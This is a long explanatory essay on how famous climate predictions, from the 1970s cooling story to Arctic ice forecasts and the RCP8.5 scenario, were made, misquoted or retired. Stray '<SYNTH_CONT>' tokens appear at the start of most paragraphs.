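The most important omission is the 20,000 years, because without that remote date the sentence reads like a forecast that an ice age was about to begin, which could be called a failure. The cut in the middle is harder to judge, because the missing words are about colder temperatures and would have suited a cooling story. But removing them joins the end of the warm period directly to the ice age. In the next sentence, which begins with "However", the report withdraws the natural forecast as a guide to the near future. Peterson and colleagues classed the report as neutral, which seems right.

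The full paragraph would have suited Schlesinger's purpose better. He accepted that more carbon dioxide would probably bring more warming, but argued that scientists were too sure of the rest. He did not claim that they had predicted an ice age and been refuted. He wrote that the old statements should give people "a dose of humility", and the board had already shown humility in 1972 by refusing to estimate the size of the effect.

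Post readers didn't learn that Schlesinger had a financial interest. Chris Mooney reported in The American Prospect (2005) that he sat on the board of Peabody Energy, a coal company. A Peabody spokesman replied that Schlesinger had formed his views before he had any connection with the firm. Regardless of who paid Schlesinger, the quotation is misleading because words are missing from it.

On 28 July 2003, three weeks after Schlesinger's article appeared, James Inhofe read the same shortened quotation to the Senate. Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired the environment committee. He introduced the quotation with Schlesinger's phrase, "Two years earlier, the board had observed", and had the article printed at the end of his speech, so he very probably took the quotation from it. The prepared text of the speech, Inhofe (2003), contains the same cuts.

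Inhofe also left out the third of Schlesinger's three quotations, which came from the Academy's 1975 report and ends with the words "we do not know". He then drew a stronger conclusion than Schlesinger had, telling the Senate that "the same environmentalists" who were hysterical about warming had been just as hysterical about cooling. His evidence about the 1970s consisted of magazine articles and the two Board quotations, and none of it came from an environmental group. According to the Congressional Record (2004), he used the shortened quotation again on 11 October 2004 as an early example of the visions of "climate change alarmists".

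The other Board quotation that both men used comes from a 1974 report and describes a fall in world temperature over the previous 20 to 30 years. This was a measurement, so it can't be a failed prediction. A nearby sentence mentions concern that people might be contributing to warming as well as cooling. A blogger who reproduced the page in *National Science Board Prediction* (2009) copied out that sentence under a headline announcing a prediction of "Global COOLING".

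### The story in books

By then the story was well established in print, and Peterson and colleagues collected examples from books and columns. In one of them, from 2007, Fred Singer and Dennis Avery wrote of the Academy's "hysterical fears" and cited a column that Singer had written for the Washington Times in 1998. A reader who follows the reference finds Singer making the same claim earlier, and still has to find the Academy's report. Singer and Avery also wrote that Ponte's book captured the mood of the time, which may be true, but given Bryson's preface, they should not have used it as a guide to the science.

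The climatologist Robert Balling wrote in *The Heated Debate* (1992) that many outspoken climate scientists of the late 1970s were certain that an ice age was returning, and that those who expected warming "were in the minority at the time". This claim is weaker for the late 1970s than for any other part of the decade, since warming was slightly ahead by then even in McFarlane's count.

In *Meltdown* (2004), Patrick Michaels claimed that the "coolers" had the upper hand while the planet cooled, and that scientists "predictably followed the temperature" when it began to warm. If that were right, it would be a good reason to distrust them, since anyone can forecast that the latest trend will continue. But many scientists had changed their minds before warming was obvious in the measurements. The Academy's panel gave its estimate of warming in 1979, when the absence of observed warming still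 counted against the theory.

Michael Crichton put the story into a novel, *State of Fear* (2004), where he didn't have to supply references for it. A character says that in the 1970s "all the climate scientists believed an ice age was coming", which is false.

People who accept climate science have repeated the story too. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens said in his 1999 BBC Reith Lectures that about 25 years earlier "orthodox scientific opinion" had been that the world was in a phase of cooling. Taken literally, that is close to the truth, because most researchers of the early 1970s accepted that the world had been cooling. He then wrongly said that people were now using much the same evidence for warming, such as heat waves, cold spells and unusual weather. That fairly describes the evidence in Newsweek and Time, but the scientists who expected warming relied on measurements of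 carbon dioxide and calculations of its effect.

### The fake Time cover

In mid-2013 a friend of David Kirtley's posted two Time covers side by side on Facebook. One, supposedly from 1977, announced a coming ice age, and the other, from 2006, warned about global warming. Kirtley (2013), in *The 1970s Ice Age Myth and Time Magazine Covers*, showed that the first was a doctored copy of Time's 9 April 2007 cover, which was about global warming. Sometime between April 2007 and Kirtley's post of June 2013, somebody changed the text and moved the date back thirty years.

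Kirtley then looked through Time's 1970s covers on the magazine's website and found none about an ice age. "The Big Freeze" of December 1973 and "The Cooling of America" of December 1979 were about the energy crisis. A second "Big Freeze", in January 1977, was about that winter's weather. Time's real article on the subject had run inside the magazine, which is presumably why someone made a fake cover.

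Gwynne's Newsweek article was a single page near the back of the magazine, but it has also been described as a cover story. *How the "Global Cooling" Story Came to Be*, Scientific American's account of what happened to the article, quotes the radio host Rush Limbaugh referring to "a 1975 Newsweek cover" about the coming ice age.

### Newsweek's admission and Gwynne's second thoughts

In September 2006 Inhofe gave another Senate speech, *Climate Change* (2006), which focused on media coverage of the subject. Shepherd (2006) reports in *Long Before Newsweek Admitted Error, MRC Study Captured the Cooling Hype* that Inhofe drew on "Fire and Ice", in which the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, surveyed a century of alarming climate journalism. That December Inhofe's committee printed the survey in the record of the hearing *Examining Climate Change and the Media*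 (2006).

Newsweek responded to the speech in October 2006, conceding that its old story had been "so spectacularly wrong about the near-term future". Newswatch's *Newsweek Changes Media Climate 31 Years after Global Cooling Story* (2006) identifies the writer of the response as Jerry Adler, a senior editor. Adler pointed out that the cooling trend had already begun to reverse when the story appeared, although the data would not show this for a few years. But he denied that the story had been wrong in the journalistic sense of "inaccurate", since some scientists had thought that the Earth might be cooling.

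RealClimate's *Global cooling, again* (2006), written by climate scientists, called this defence "rather self-serving". It objected that the headline and most of the text implied cooling and serious trouble with food supplies, while the Academy's caution got only a minor paragraph.

Gwynne eventually gave them some support. In Inside Science's *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong* (2014), he wrote that the hypotheses he had reported seemed right at the time but were seriously incomplete, and that he hadn't told the full story. He also wrote that he had been "over-enthusiastic", that climate science didn't justify the link he had suggested between cooling and tornadoes, and that his prediction about world food production "had scant research to back it".

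This last concession matters because the claim about food, which Gwynne had called almost unanimous among meteorologists, is the article's clearest forecast. If there was little research behind it, Adler's defence fails for that claim, and Newsweek is at least as responsible for the error as the scientists are. Gwynne wasn't entirely consistent about this. In the Scientific American interview, also from 2014, he said of the story "I stand by it. It was accurate at the time", though he admitted that Newsweek might have "pushed the envelope" further than he wanted.

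### What people lose when they copy

Apart from the forged cover, hardly any of this required anyone to lie. Shortening a passage is usually enough to distort it, because qualifications are the easiest words to cut. Quotations of the Board left out its 20,000 years, and citing only the headline leaves out the few hundred years in Time and the two centuries in Science Digest. The verb that introduces a quotation can also make a measurement sound like a forecast. In 2004 Inhofe said that Time had "warned" readers, and then quoted its statement that the atmosphere had been growing cooler for three decades.

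The number of scientists also grows as the story is retold. Time wrote that "a growing number of scientists" were "beginning to suspect" a global upheaval, and Adler wrote only of "some scientists". In Balling's book they became "many", with dissenters in a minority, and in Crichton's novel they became "all". Writers with no wish to attack climate science also overstate the agreement. El-Hai wrote that Gwynne's meteorologists were almost unanimous that the planet was getting colder, but Gwynne had described them as almost unanimous about harvests.

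Citing magazines instead of papers is the most serious flaw in the argument from failed predictions, because the argument depends on the same kind of expert having been wrong before. After quoting Newsweek in 2003, Inhofe told the Senate that "these are the same guys who talk about global warming today". The Fox News host Sean Hannity used Time in the same way, asking how anyone could believe "the same people" who had predicted an ice age. If those people were magazine journalists, their record is a reason to be careful with magazines, but an argument for distrusting climatologists has to cite forecasts that climatologists made.

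People kept citing the article after Newsweek's admission. In March 2007, *What Happened to Global Cooling?* (Benoit, 2007) opened with Gwynne's warning about food, and Gwynne wrote in 2014 that the article had reportedly become the most cited in Newsweek's history. In September 2025, President Trump told the cooling story to the United Nations without citing a magazine.

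## Which other famous failed predictions were really made?

Several of the other famous failed predictions were really made, including forecasts of mass famine in the 1970s and of no summer ice in the Arctic Ocean by 2013. Others began as warnings about what would happen if nobody acted, as deadlines for reaching a treaty, or as a politician's version of a scientist's work.

The best-known collection is *Wrong Again*, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, in September 2019. They took many of the newspaper clippings from Tony Heller, who had posted them on the sceptical site RealClimateScience. Their list has 29 dated entries, though *Goose eggs*, a news report on its launch, gave the number as 30. Breitbart ran a version with 41 entries, which *Disaster predictions that haven’t come true* (2019) passed on to readers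 of The Madera Tribune, a local paper in California. The Washington Times (2019) printed a selection the next day. Watts Up With That?'s *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline* starts in 1960, and the blog was still updating it in December 2026.

Ebell and Milloy name a source for each entry, which makes the list easy to check. Seven entries concern the cooling scare of the 1970s and five concern an ice-free Arctic. The predictions of an ice age by 2070 and a Siberian climate in Britain by 2020 weren't yet due when the list came out. The prediction about Britain comes from a scenario that consultants Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall wrote for the Pentagon in 2003. They called it plausible but not the most likely outcome.

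"Acid Rain Kills Life in Lakes" is a 1980 newspaper headline in the present tense, not a prediction. Ebell and Milloy answer it with a 1990 press report on the findings of a federal research programme. But according to Science Feedback's *Scientists didn’t announce impending environmental catastrophes every decade since the 1970s*, that programme concluded that acid rain had damaged some lakes and streams in the eastern United States and Canada.

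### Warnings that lost their conditions

The 1989 warning that President Trump cited at the United Nations appears on the list as "Rising seas to 'obliterate' nations by 2000". It came from Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme. In *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked*, an Associated Press article, Spielmann (1989) reported that Brown thought rising seas could wipe out entire nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000". The year 2000 was the deadline for governments to act, since Brown said they had ten years before the greenhouse effect went beyond human control. He expected the sea to rise by up to three feet, enough to cover the Maldives, but the article gives no date for that.

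Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) traced Brown's figures to papers for a conference on sea-level rise later in 1989. The papers describe what a rise of one or two metres would do to places such as Bangladesh, but don't mention the year 2000 or a ten-year window. The window seems to have been Brown's own idea, and he wasn't a climate scientist. The IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, projected a rise of 0.66 metres by 2100 if emissions were high, with a range of 0.31 to 1.1 metres. Brown's three feet, about 0.9 metres, is within that range.

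Restoring the condition shows that Brown didn't predict that nations would be under water by 2000, but it doesn't show that he was right. Nobody reversed the warming by 2000, so his claim now implies that the loss of low-lying countries is beyond our control, and we can't check that yet. We can check his forecast of warming. LaCapria (2019), in *Is a 1989 ‘U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked’ Article*, quotes Brown's most conservative estimate from the same story, which was 1 to 7 degrees Fahrenheit over the next 30 years. The world warmed by about 1 degree, at the bottom of his range. LaCapria argues that the article's predictions hadn't failed, because experts have since linked wildfires, floods and other extreme weather to earlier warnings. That is too generous, because extreme weather elsewhere doesn't test whether low-lying countries such as the Maldives will be lost.

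The ozone entry omits a different kind of condition, that emissions would continue. In 1974 newspapers reported a "great peril to life" from gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Ebell and Milloy reply that nobody has observed any such peril. But in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases. Science Feedback cites a simulation in which, without any regulation, the world would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a model. Still, since people removed most of the cause, the absence of the harm is hardly evidence that the warning was wrong.

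A more recent case is too late for the 2019 list but has become just as famous. In January 2018 James Anderson, a Harvard chemist known for his work on ozone, gave a lecture at the University of Chicago. McMahon, in *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change*, reported for Forbes that Anderson thought recovery all but impossible without a transformation of industry on the scale of the Second World War, and that it had to happen within five years. *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023), by FactCheck.org, follows what happened next:

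1. In February 2018 a website called Grit Post ran a headline saying that humans would go extinct "if We Don't Fix Climate Change by 2023".
2. On 21 June 2018 Greta Thunberg, two months before the school strike that made her known, quoted the article in a tweet. It said that a top scientist was warning that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years".
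3. On 21 June 2023 Donald Trump Jr. shared a post according to which Thunberg had predicted the beginning of the end of the world for that very day.

Grit Post added the claim about extinction, and the 2023 posts presented the deadline for action as the date of the disaster. Thunberg repeated Grit Post's error but didn't predict that anyone would be dead by 2023. Anderson told FactCheck.org that the quotation about wiping out humanity was a "complete fabrication".

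But Anderson himself had made a forecast that failed. McMahon quotes him as saying that the chance of any permanent ice being left in the Arctic after 2022 "is essentially zero". FactCheck.org gives a milder version, about what would happen if ice kept disappearing at the 2018 rate, but McMahon's quotation contains no such condition. FactCheck.org also reports Anderson's explanation that Greenland had protected the last 15 to 20% of the floating ice. A reader of the fact check correctly learns that Thunberg's critics misquoted her, but could easily miss that a Harvard professor had been badly wrong about the ice.

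### The West Side Highway

The list includes a prediction that New York's West Side Highway would be under water by 2019. The source is Salon's *Stormy weather* (2001), an interview with the journalist Bob Reiss. Reiss recalled asking the climate scientist James Hansen in 1988 or 1989 what would look different outside the window in 20 years if he was right about the greenhouse effect. Hansen answered that the highway would be under water. He added that there would be different birds, tape across the windows because of high winds, and more police cars because crime rises with the heat. Later in the interview Reiss gave the period as "20 or 30 years", and Ebell and Milloy evidently used the longer figure.

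Reiss's book *The Coming Storm*, published that same year, gives a different version of the question. Reiss had asked Hansen to imagine the view in 40 years with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. *Examining Hansen's prediction about the West Side Highway* (ClimateHawk, 2011) quotes messages from both men confirming this version. Reiss explained that the book was correct and that he had been "off in years" in a casual phone interview. Hansen's remark therefore applies to 2028, and only if carbon dioxide has reached 560 parts per million, double the pre-industrial level. It is now around 430, so the condition won't be met.

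The correction came two decades after the conversation, which could raise suspicion, but Reiss wrote the book from his notes, before critics had taken up the remark, and ClimateHawk's post had been online for eight years when the list appeared. Even with the condition restored, Hansen's flooded highway after 40 years looks like a bold guess next to the IPCC's two thirds of a metre of sea level rise by 2100. He was speculating for a journalist who wanted a vivid picture. The temperature projections he published in 1988 are a much better test of his science.

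### Gore, Maslowski and the Arctic ice

The list names Al Gore as predicting an ice-free Arctic by 2013, and a second entry, "Arctic ice-free by 2014", dates from the day of his speech at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. Gore told the summit that, according to some models, there was a 75% chance that the polar ice cap would be completely ice-free during some of the summer months within five to seven years. He was more careless in a television interview five days earlier. *Palin vs. Gore Climate Showdown* (Henig and Bank, 2009) quotes him as saying that the rest of the ice cap "is expected to go completely within the next decade". He didn't mention summer, though even the most dramatic scientific projections still had ice in winter.

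At Copenhagen, Gore attributed the figures to Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. Maslowski disowned them, telling the British press "I would never try to estimate likelihood at anything as exact as this" and saying he had spoken of nearly ice-free conditions. Devlin (2009), in *Al Gore tries to cool 'climate spin'*, reported that Gore's office then issued a formal correction, saying that Gore "misspoke" and had meant nearly ice-free. Gore had told the summit that the figures were fresh, but Westword's *Who do you believe about vanishing Arctic ice* reports that his office admitted the 75% was a ballpark figure from a conversation several years earlier.

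Maslowski had himself made a prediction much like the one Gore attributed to him. Amos (2007), in *Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'*, reported for the BBC on a conference talk in which Maslowski's team presented modelling that pointed to ice-free summers within five or six years. A contributor's post on HuffPost, *Firestorm in the Arctic*, cited a 2008 interview in which Maslowski agreed that he had projected the possible loss of the summer ice by 2013. A National Review post noted that he had published such a prediction through the Danish Climate Centre less than two weeks before Gore's speech. Gore did not invent the idea or the approximate date, but he wrongly attributed an exact probability and the word "completely" to Maslowski. The list then presented the result as Gore's own prediction.

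Lists of failed predictions now misattribute a forecast to Thunberg in the same way. The Washington Free Beacon's *Top 10 Catastrophic Climate Predictions That Failed* correctly attributes the forecast of no floating ice by 2022 to Anderson in its introduction, but attributes it to Thunberg in its tenth item.

Gore's forecast was one of a series:

| Made in | Speaker | Forecast for the Arctic |
|---|---|---|
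| 2007 | Maslowski | Ice-free summers within 5 or 6 years |
| 2008 | Hansen | Ice-free summers in 5 to 10 years |
| 2009 | Gore, citing Maslowski | 75% chance of ice-free summer months within 5 to 7 years |
| 2011 | Maslowski | "Best guess" of 2016 for ice-free summers |
| 2012 | Maslowski and colleagues | Nearly ice-free summers in 2016 at the earliest, give or take 3 years |
| 2012–13 | Peter Wadhams | Ice-free summers as soon as 2015 or 2016 |
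| 2018 | Anderson | Almost no chance of permanent ice after 2022 |

None of these predictions came true. Researchers usually call the Arctic nearly ice-free when the ice covers less than one million square kilometres. In September 2012, the lowest September on record, it covered about 3.6 million. The National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports a minimum of 4.60 million this year.

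The list's entry for 2016 was a simple estimate that gained authority when it was reported. Ahmed (2013) told Guardian readers that a US Navy project's complex modelling made its projections more accurate than others. But Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, found that the date came from an older, simpler model and wasn't a Navy forecast. In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice*, Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues (2012) had calculated how long the ice left in late 2007 would last if its volume kept shrinking at the same rate. They admitted "high uncertainty" and gave the date only as a lower bound, meaning the earliest plausible date. A lower bound is hard to refute, but a year earlier the same team had given 2016 as its best guess, according to BBC News' *New warning on Arctic sea ice melt*.

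Carbon Brief's *Arctic summers could be nearly ice free by 2050* describes how Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge professor, too extended the recent trend and arrived at 2016. The list's entry for 2015 comes from an interview he gave to the Guardian in July 2013. He was wrong even though he had spent his career studying sea ice. The failure did not make him more cautious. Anderson (2021), in *A Near-term Climate Cataclysm?*, reports his view that climate disasters could make parts of the Earth uninhabitable in as little as five years, a period that ended in August 2026. That does not count as a failed forecast, because he claimed only that it could happen.

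Other specialists saw the flaw at the time. In Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice free*, Ted Scambos of the National Snow and Ice Data Center called 2016 unlikely because the last two million square kilometres of ice should be thicker. Even one winter produces some thick ice, because ice piles up against the coasts of Canada and Greenland. A straight line through the years when thin ice was melting therefore reaches zero too soon. *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* compares three ways of estimating the date. Extending the trend in volume gave about 2020 or earlier, assuming a few more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave about 2030, and climate models gave 2040 or later.

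Even in 2009, most experts gave later dates than Gore. Devlin reported that most researchers expected nearly ice-free conditions in 20 to 30 years, and the Red Deer Advocate's *Gore at climate talks* included an official American estimate of 30 years alongside Gore's. Asked about Gore's date, the ice scientist Mark Serreze said it was "possible but not likely" and that his centre was sticking with 2030. These forecasts aren't due yet, so they haven't failed, although 2030 now looks early. In *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, Thoman (2026) finds no significant trend since 2007, but reports that this year's minimum is nearly 15% below that of any year before 2007 and that the typical minimum has fallen by 34% since the early 1980s. The ice has shrunk, as the people who forecast an ice-free summer said it would, but much more slowly than they expected.

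Fact-checkers have also sometimes been too lenient on forecasters. Science Feedback examined a popular claim that scientists in the 2000s expected the ice caps to be gone in ten years, and replied that the large ice sheets on land would take centuries or millennia to melt. That is correct, but many people who remember such a forecast are probably remembering Maslowski's, which was about floating ice.

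### Deadlines for action

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming. In the scenarios that kept warming to about that level, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 to 2030. Since 2030 was 12 years away, newspapers reported that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, said the world would end in 12 years if we didn't address climate change. She later said nobody should have taken this literally. Fox News introduced a list of failed predictions about 2020 with the question "Will the world end in 12 years?"

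The IPCC had calculated how quickly emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C. If they fall more slowly, warming will probably exceed that limit, and the damage will be greater at 2°C than at 1.5°C. The IPCC hadn't predicted that anything in particular would happen in 2030. If people are still alive in 2031, that will refute Ocasio-Cortez's sentence, assuming she meant it, but not the IPCC's report.

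Three entries on the 2019 list present deadlines for action as forecasts of disaster. Prince Charles said in July 2009 that there were eight years left to save the planet. That October the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, said there were 50 days left, roughly the time until the Copenhagen summit. In May 2014 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, spoke of 500 days to avoid climate chaos, with the Paris conference due at the end of the following year. Ebell and Milloy's version, "Only 500 days before 'climate chaos'", replaces "to avoid" with "before", so a negotiating deadline reads as a forecast.

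I'd call these statements bad rhetoric rather than bad forecasts.

Critics are right to complain when a speaker announces a last chance and then another a few years later, because listeners cannot tell whether the first was real.

### Famine, snow and glaciers

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, really did predict mass famine. He wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death", whatever emergency programmes anyone began. The first entry on the list, "Dire famine by 1975", comes from a newspaper report of his views in November 1967. Terrible famines did occur in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and new varieties of wheat and rice helped harvests grow faster than the population. The forecast can't be defended as conditional, because Ehrlich had ruled out a rescue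 in advance.

According to the list, Ehrlich also said in 1969 that everyone would disappear "in a cloud of blue steam" by 1989. *Idiotic Environmental Predictions* (Williams, 2019) gives a longer quotation that includes the condition "unless we're extremely lucky", which still makes disaster the likely outcome. Huggins recounts that in 1971 Ehrlich told a British audience he would "take even money" that England would not exist in 2000. Even money means a probability of about one half, so this forecast was less certain than the one about famine, though no more sensible. We can learn little about climate science from Ehrlich's record, because he was a biologist writing about population and food, and his errors were mainly about how farmers and governments would respond.

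In March 2000 the Independent reported that David Viner, a senior researcher at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, thought winter snowfall would become "a very rare and exciting event" within a few years. Liddle reproduces the passage in the Spectator, including the sentence that made it famous: "Children just aren't going to know what snow is." The words "within a few years" are the reporter's, so Viner may have put the timing differently. He also said that heavy snow would return occasionally and would probably cause chaos in 20 years' time because people would be unprepared.

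The timing was wrong. The University of Bristol's *Why snow days are becoming increasingly rare in the UK* lists widespread snow in the winter of 2009–10, in 2013 and in 2018, so British children born in 2000 did know what snow was. It also confirms that the number of snow days has fallen as the background temperature has risen. A Met Office spokesman was more careful, telling the New Statesman (2002) that snow would become very rare "over the next 100 years".

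The IPCC's best-known error was in its 2007 assessment. The chapter on Asia put the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. It cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation group, which had taken the date from a 1999 New Scientist article reporting the view of an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. The chapter also gave figures for the glaciers shrinking from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. This contradicts the claim that they would disappear, and the starting figure is many times the area they cover. Both figures match a 1996 estimate for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, but that estimate gave the date as 2350.

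Reviewers queried the passage before publication, but it stayed in the chapter. In late 2009 the Canadian glaciologist Graham Cogley and others traced the date back through its sources. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had meanwhile used the term "voodoo science" to dismiss an Indian government paper that was less alarming about the glaciers. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC conceded that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the panel's standards of evidence hadn't been properly applied.

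We can already call this prediction a failure, because many of the glaciers are far too thick to melt by 2035. The date did appear in an assessment, though not in the summary for policymakers or the volume on physical science, where glaciologists had reviewed the state of the world's ice. Of all the cases critics cite, this one can therefore most fairly be called an error by "the experts" as an institution.

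### Which forecasts people get to hear about

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon, the predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020 without the catastrophe happening. About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty about the date.

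Fischbeck's claim that all the expired forecasts were wrong seems too strong, because some were probably deadlines like those of 2009 and 2014. The university's summary names Prince Charles as a serial offender, but says he warned of ecosystem collapse "if actions were not taken". The sample also can't show how often climate forecasts fail in general, because Rode and Fischbeck set out to collect predictions of catastrophe, and nobody would be left to see a prediction of the world's end come true.

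They found that forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and later ones 21 years ahead, and concluded that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. But the individual forecasts varied a lot. Only 11 were made before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired forecasts must be among the 68 later ones. More than half of those 68 therefore predicted catastrophe within 20 years, and a smaller number of distant dates raised the average.

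Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. Forecasts with no mention of uncertainty also tended to have more online search results, which the study used as a measure of visibility. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science".

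Search results are a crude measure, and unhedged forecasts may get more of them for reasons other than the lack of hedging. A prince gets more coverage than a glaciologist whatever he says, so if princes also hedge less, unhedged forecasts will be more visible even if hedging itself has no effect on coverage. Critics' lists also inflate the count, since every reprint of a failed prediction creates another searchable page. Whatever the cause, the forecasts people are most likely to come across are disproportionately confident, and confident forecasts come disproportionately from people who aren't scientists.

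Forecasts with firm dates affect what the public remembers as the scientists' record, because they make good headlines both when they are issued and when the date passes. Serreze's "possible but not likely" and the Met Office spokesman's hundred years were better forecasts than Gore's and Viner's, but people who compile lists of failed predictions could not use them.

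## Was the highest emissions scenario a failed prediction?

The highest emissions scenario, RCP8.5, was not a failed prediction, because the researchers who built it never said the world would follow it. Many other researchers and journalists wrongly said it would, by calling it "business as usual". When scientists left such high emissions out of the next round of climate modelling in 2026, President Trump announced that experts had admitted their projections were wrong.

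### What RCP8.5 assumed

RCP8.5 was one of four "representative concentration pathways", which researchers selected in 2007 and described in 2011 so that climate modellers could use the same inputs. The 8.5 is the forcing it reaches by 2100, in watts per square metre. The other three reach 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0. Keywan Riahi led the team that built RCP8.5 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria.

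The team imagined a world with no climate policy, about 12 billion people by 2100 and far more coal use, in which annual carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that this would take a fivefold increase in coal use, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". The scenario looked less strange in 2011. In *Factcheck*, a 2026 article for the website Carbon Brief, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather point out that global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries.

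RCP8.5 served both as a no-policy baseline and as a way to explore the effects of very high greenhouse gas levels. Its emissions were higher than those in about 90% of the baseline scenarios published at the time, all of which assumed no climate policy. Those scenarios weren't a random sample of possible futures, so this ranking doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening. Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University, who helped lead the work on both the old and the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that".

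Its successor, SSP5-8.5, came out in 2017 from a team at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, and reaches the same forcing under different assumptions. The population peaks around the middle of the century and falls to about 7 billion, but people get rich quickly by burning fossil fuels. The two scenarios contradict each other as forecasts of society and make sense together only as two ways of reaching 8.5 watts per square metre.

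The warming figures below are relative to pre-industrial times. The figures for the old scenarios come from IPCC assessments, and those for the new ones are preliminary estimates from a simple climate model.

| Scenario | Warming |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.3°C in 2081–2100 (range 3.2 to 5.4) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.4°C in 2081–2100 (range 3.3 to 5.7) |
| New High scenario | About 3.3°C in 2100 (range 2.5 to 4.4) |
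| Roughly the current course | 2.5 to 3°C by the end of the century |
| New Very Low scenario | Peak of about 1.7°C, then about 1.5°C in 2100 |

The old figures are averages over twenty years, so the table slightly understates how far the top of the range has come down. The current course leads to roughly one and a half degrees less warming than RCP8.5, but still about twice the 1.5°C that governments hoped to stay within.

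### Who retired it, and why

Every six to eight years, modelling centres around the world run the same set of experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), so that researchers can compare the results. A group called ScenarioMIP designs the emissions scenarios for these runs. On 7 April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible".

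Their reasons were the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. Until the early 2010s, emissions roughly followed RCP8.5. Then their growth slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

The group also raised the low end of the range, because many of the old low-emissions scenarios had assumed cuts in the 2020s that didn't happen. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that the loss of the low end was "by far the most important news", since even the lowest new scenario overshoots 1.5°C (*Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, 2026).

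The new High scenario has emissions "as high as judged to be plausible". In it, governments roll back their climate policies, nationalism and regional conflict end cooperation, renewables stop getting cheaper, and interest in fossil fuels revives. The highest emissions in the set are about a third above today's by 2100, whereas in RCP8.5 they triple. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that High is not a "business-as-usual" scenario. They acknowledge that it involves burning considerably more fossil fuel than known reserves, the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology, though much less than the estimated total in the ground. Critics had long objected that RCP8.5 involved burning more coal than the world's recoverable reserves, and if that were enough to rule out a scenario, it might rule out High too.

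"Plausible" means having a non-negligible likelihood, which van Vuuren and colleagues call "a subjective judgment". They decline to give probabilities because the methods for estimating them depend on choices that the field doesn't agree on. They also ask the teams that build the scenarios to ignore any damage that warming would do to the economy, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. So High is plausible only on the assumption that more than three degrees of warming wouldn't harm the economy.

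The decision followed several rounds of consultation and review. Seventy-eight people attended the first meeting, in Reading or online, in June 2023, according to the meeting report, *ScenarioMIP workshop*. The group then held two webinars, sent a draft to about 80 advisers, opened a second draft to public comment, and went through the journal's public review. The World Climate Research Programme, which runs CMIP, gave its formal approval in the *Joint endorsement statement on the process and proposed scenarios for CMIP7*. The IPCC also commented, but van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that its input was "no different from any other review comment".

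One complaint about the process is that too few people control it. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised the use of RCP8.5 for years, counts 64 participants in the new exercise in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*. He finds that 21 of them co-wrote at least one of the papers behind the older scenarios, and that two of the three co-chairs worked on all three of the founding papers. He has a point, because people are slow to declare their own work out of date. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their objection about coal nine years before RCP8.5 was retired. But insiders did eventually reject their own work, since the 44 people who wrote the paper retiring RCP8.5 include Riahi, who led the work on that scenario.

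### What Trump claimed in May and November

On 16 May 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC. In response to an inquiry from FactCheck.org, a White House spokeswoman said that climate activists were still wrong and the president was still right.

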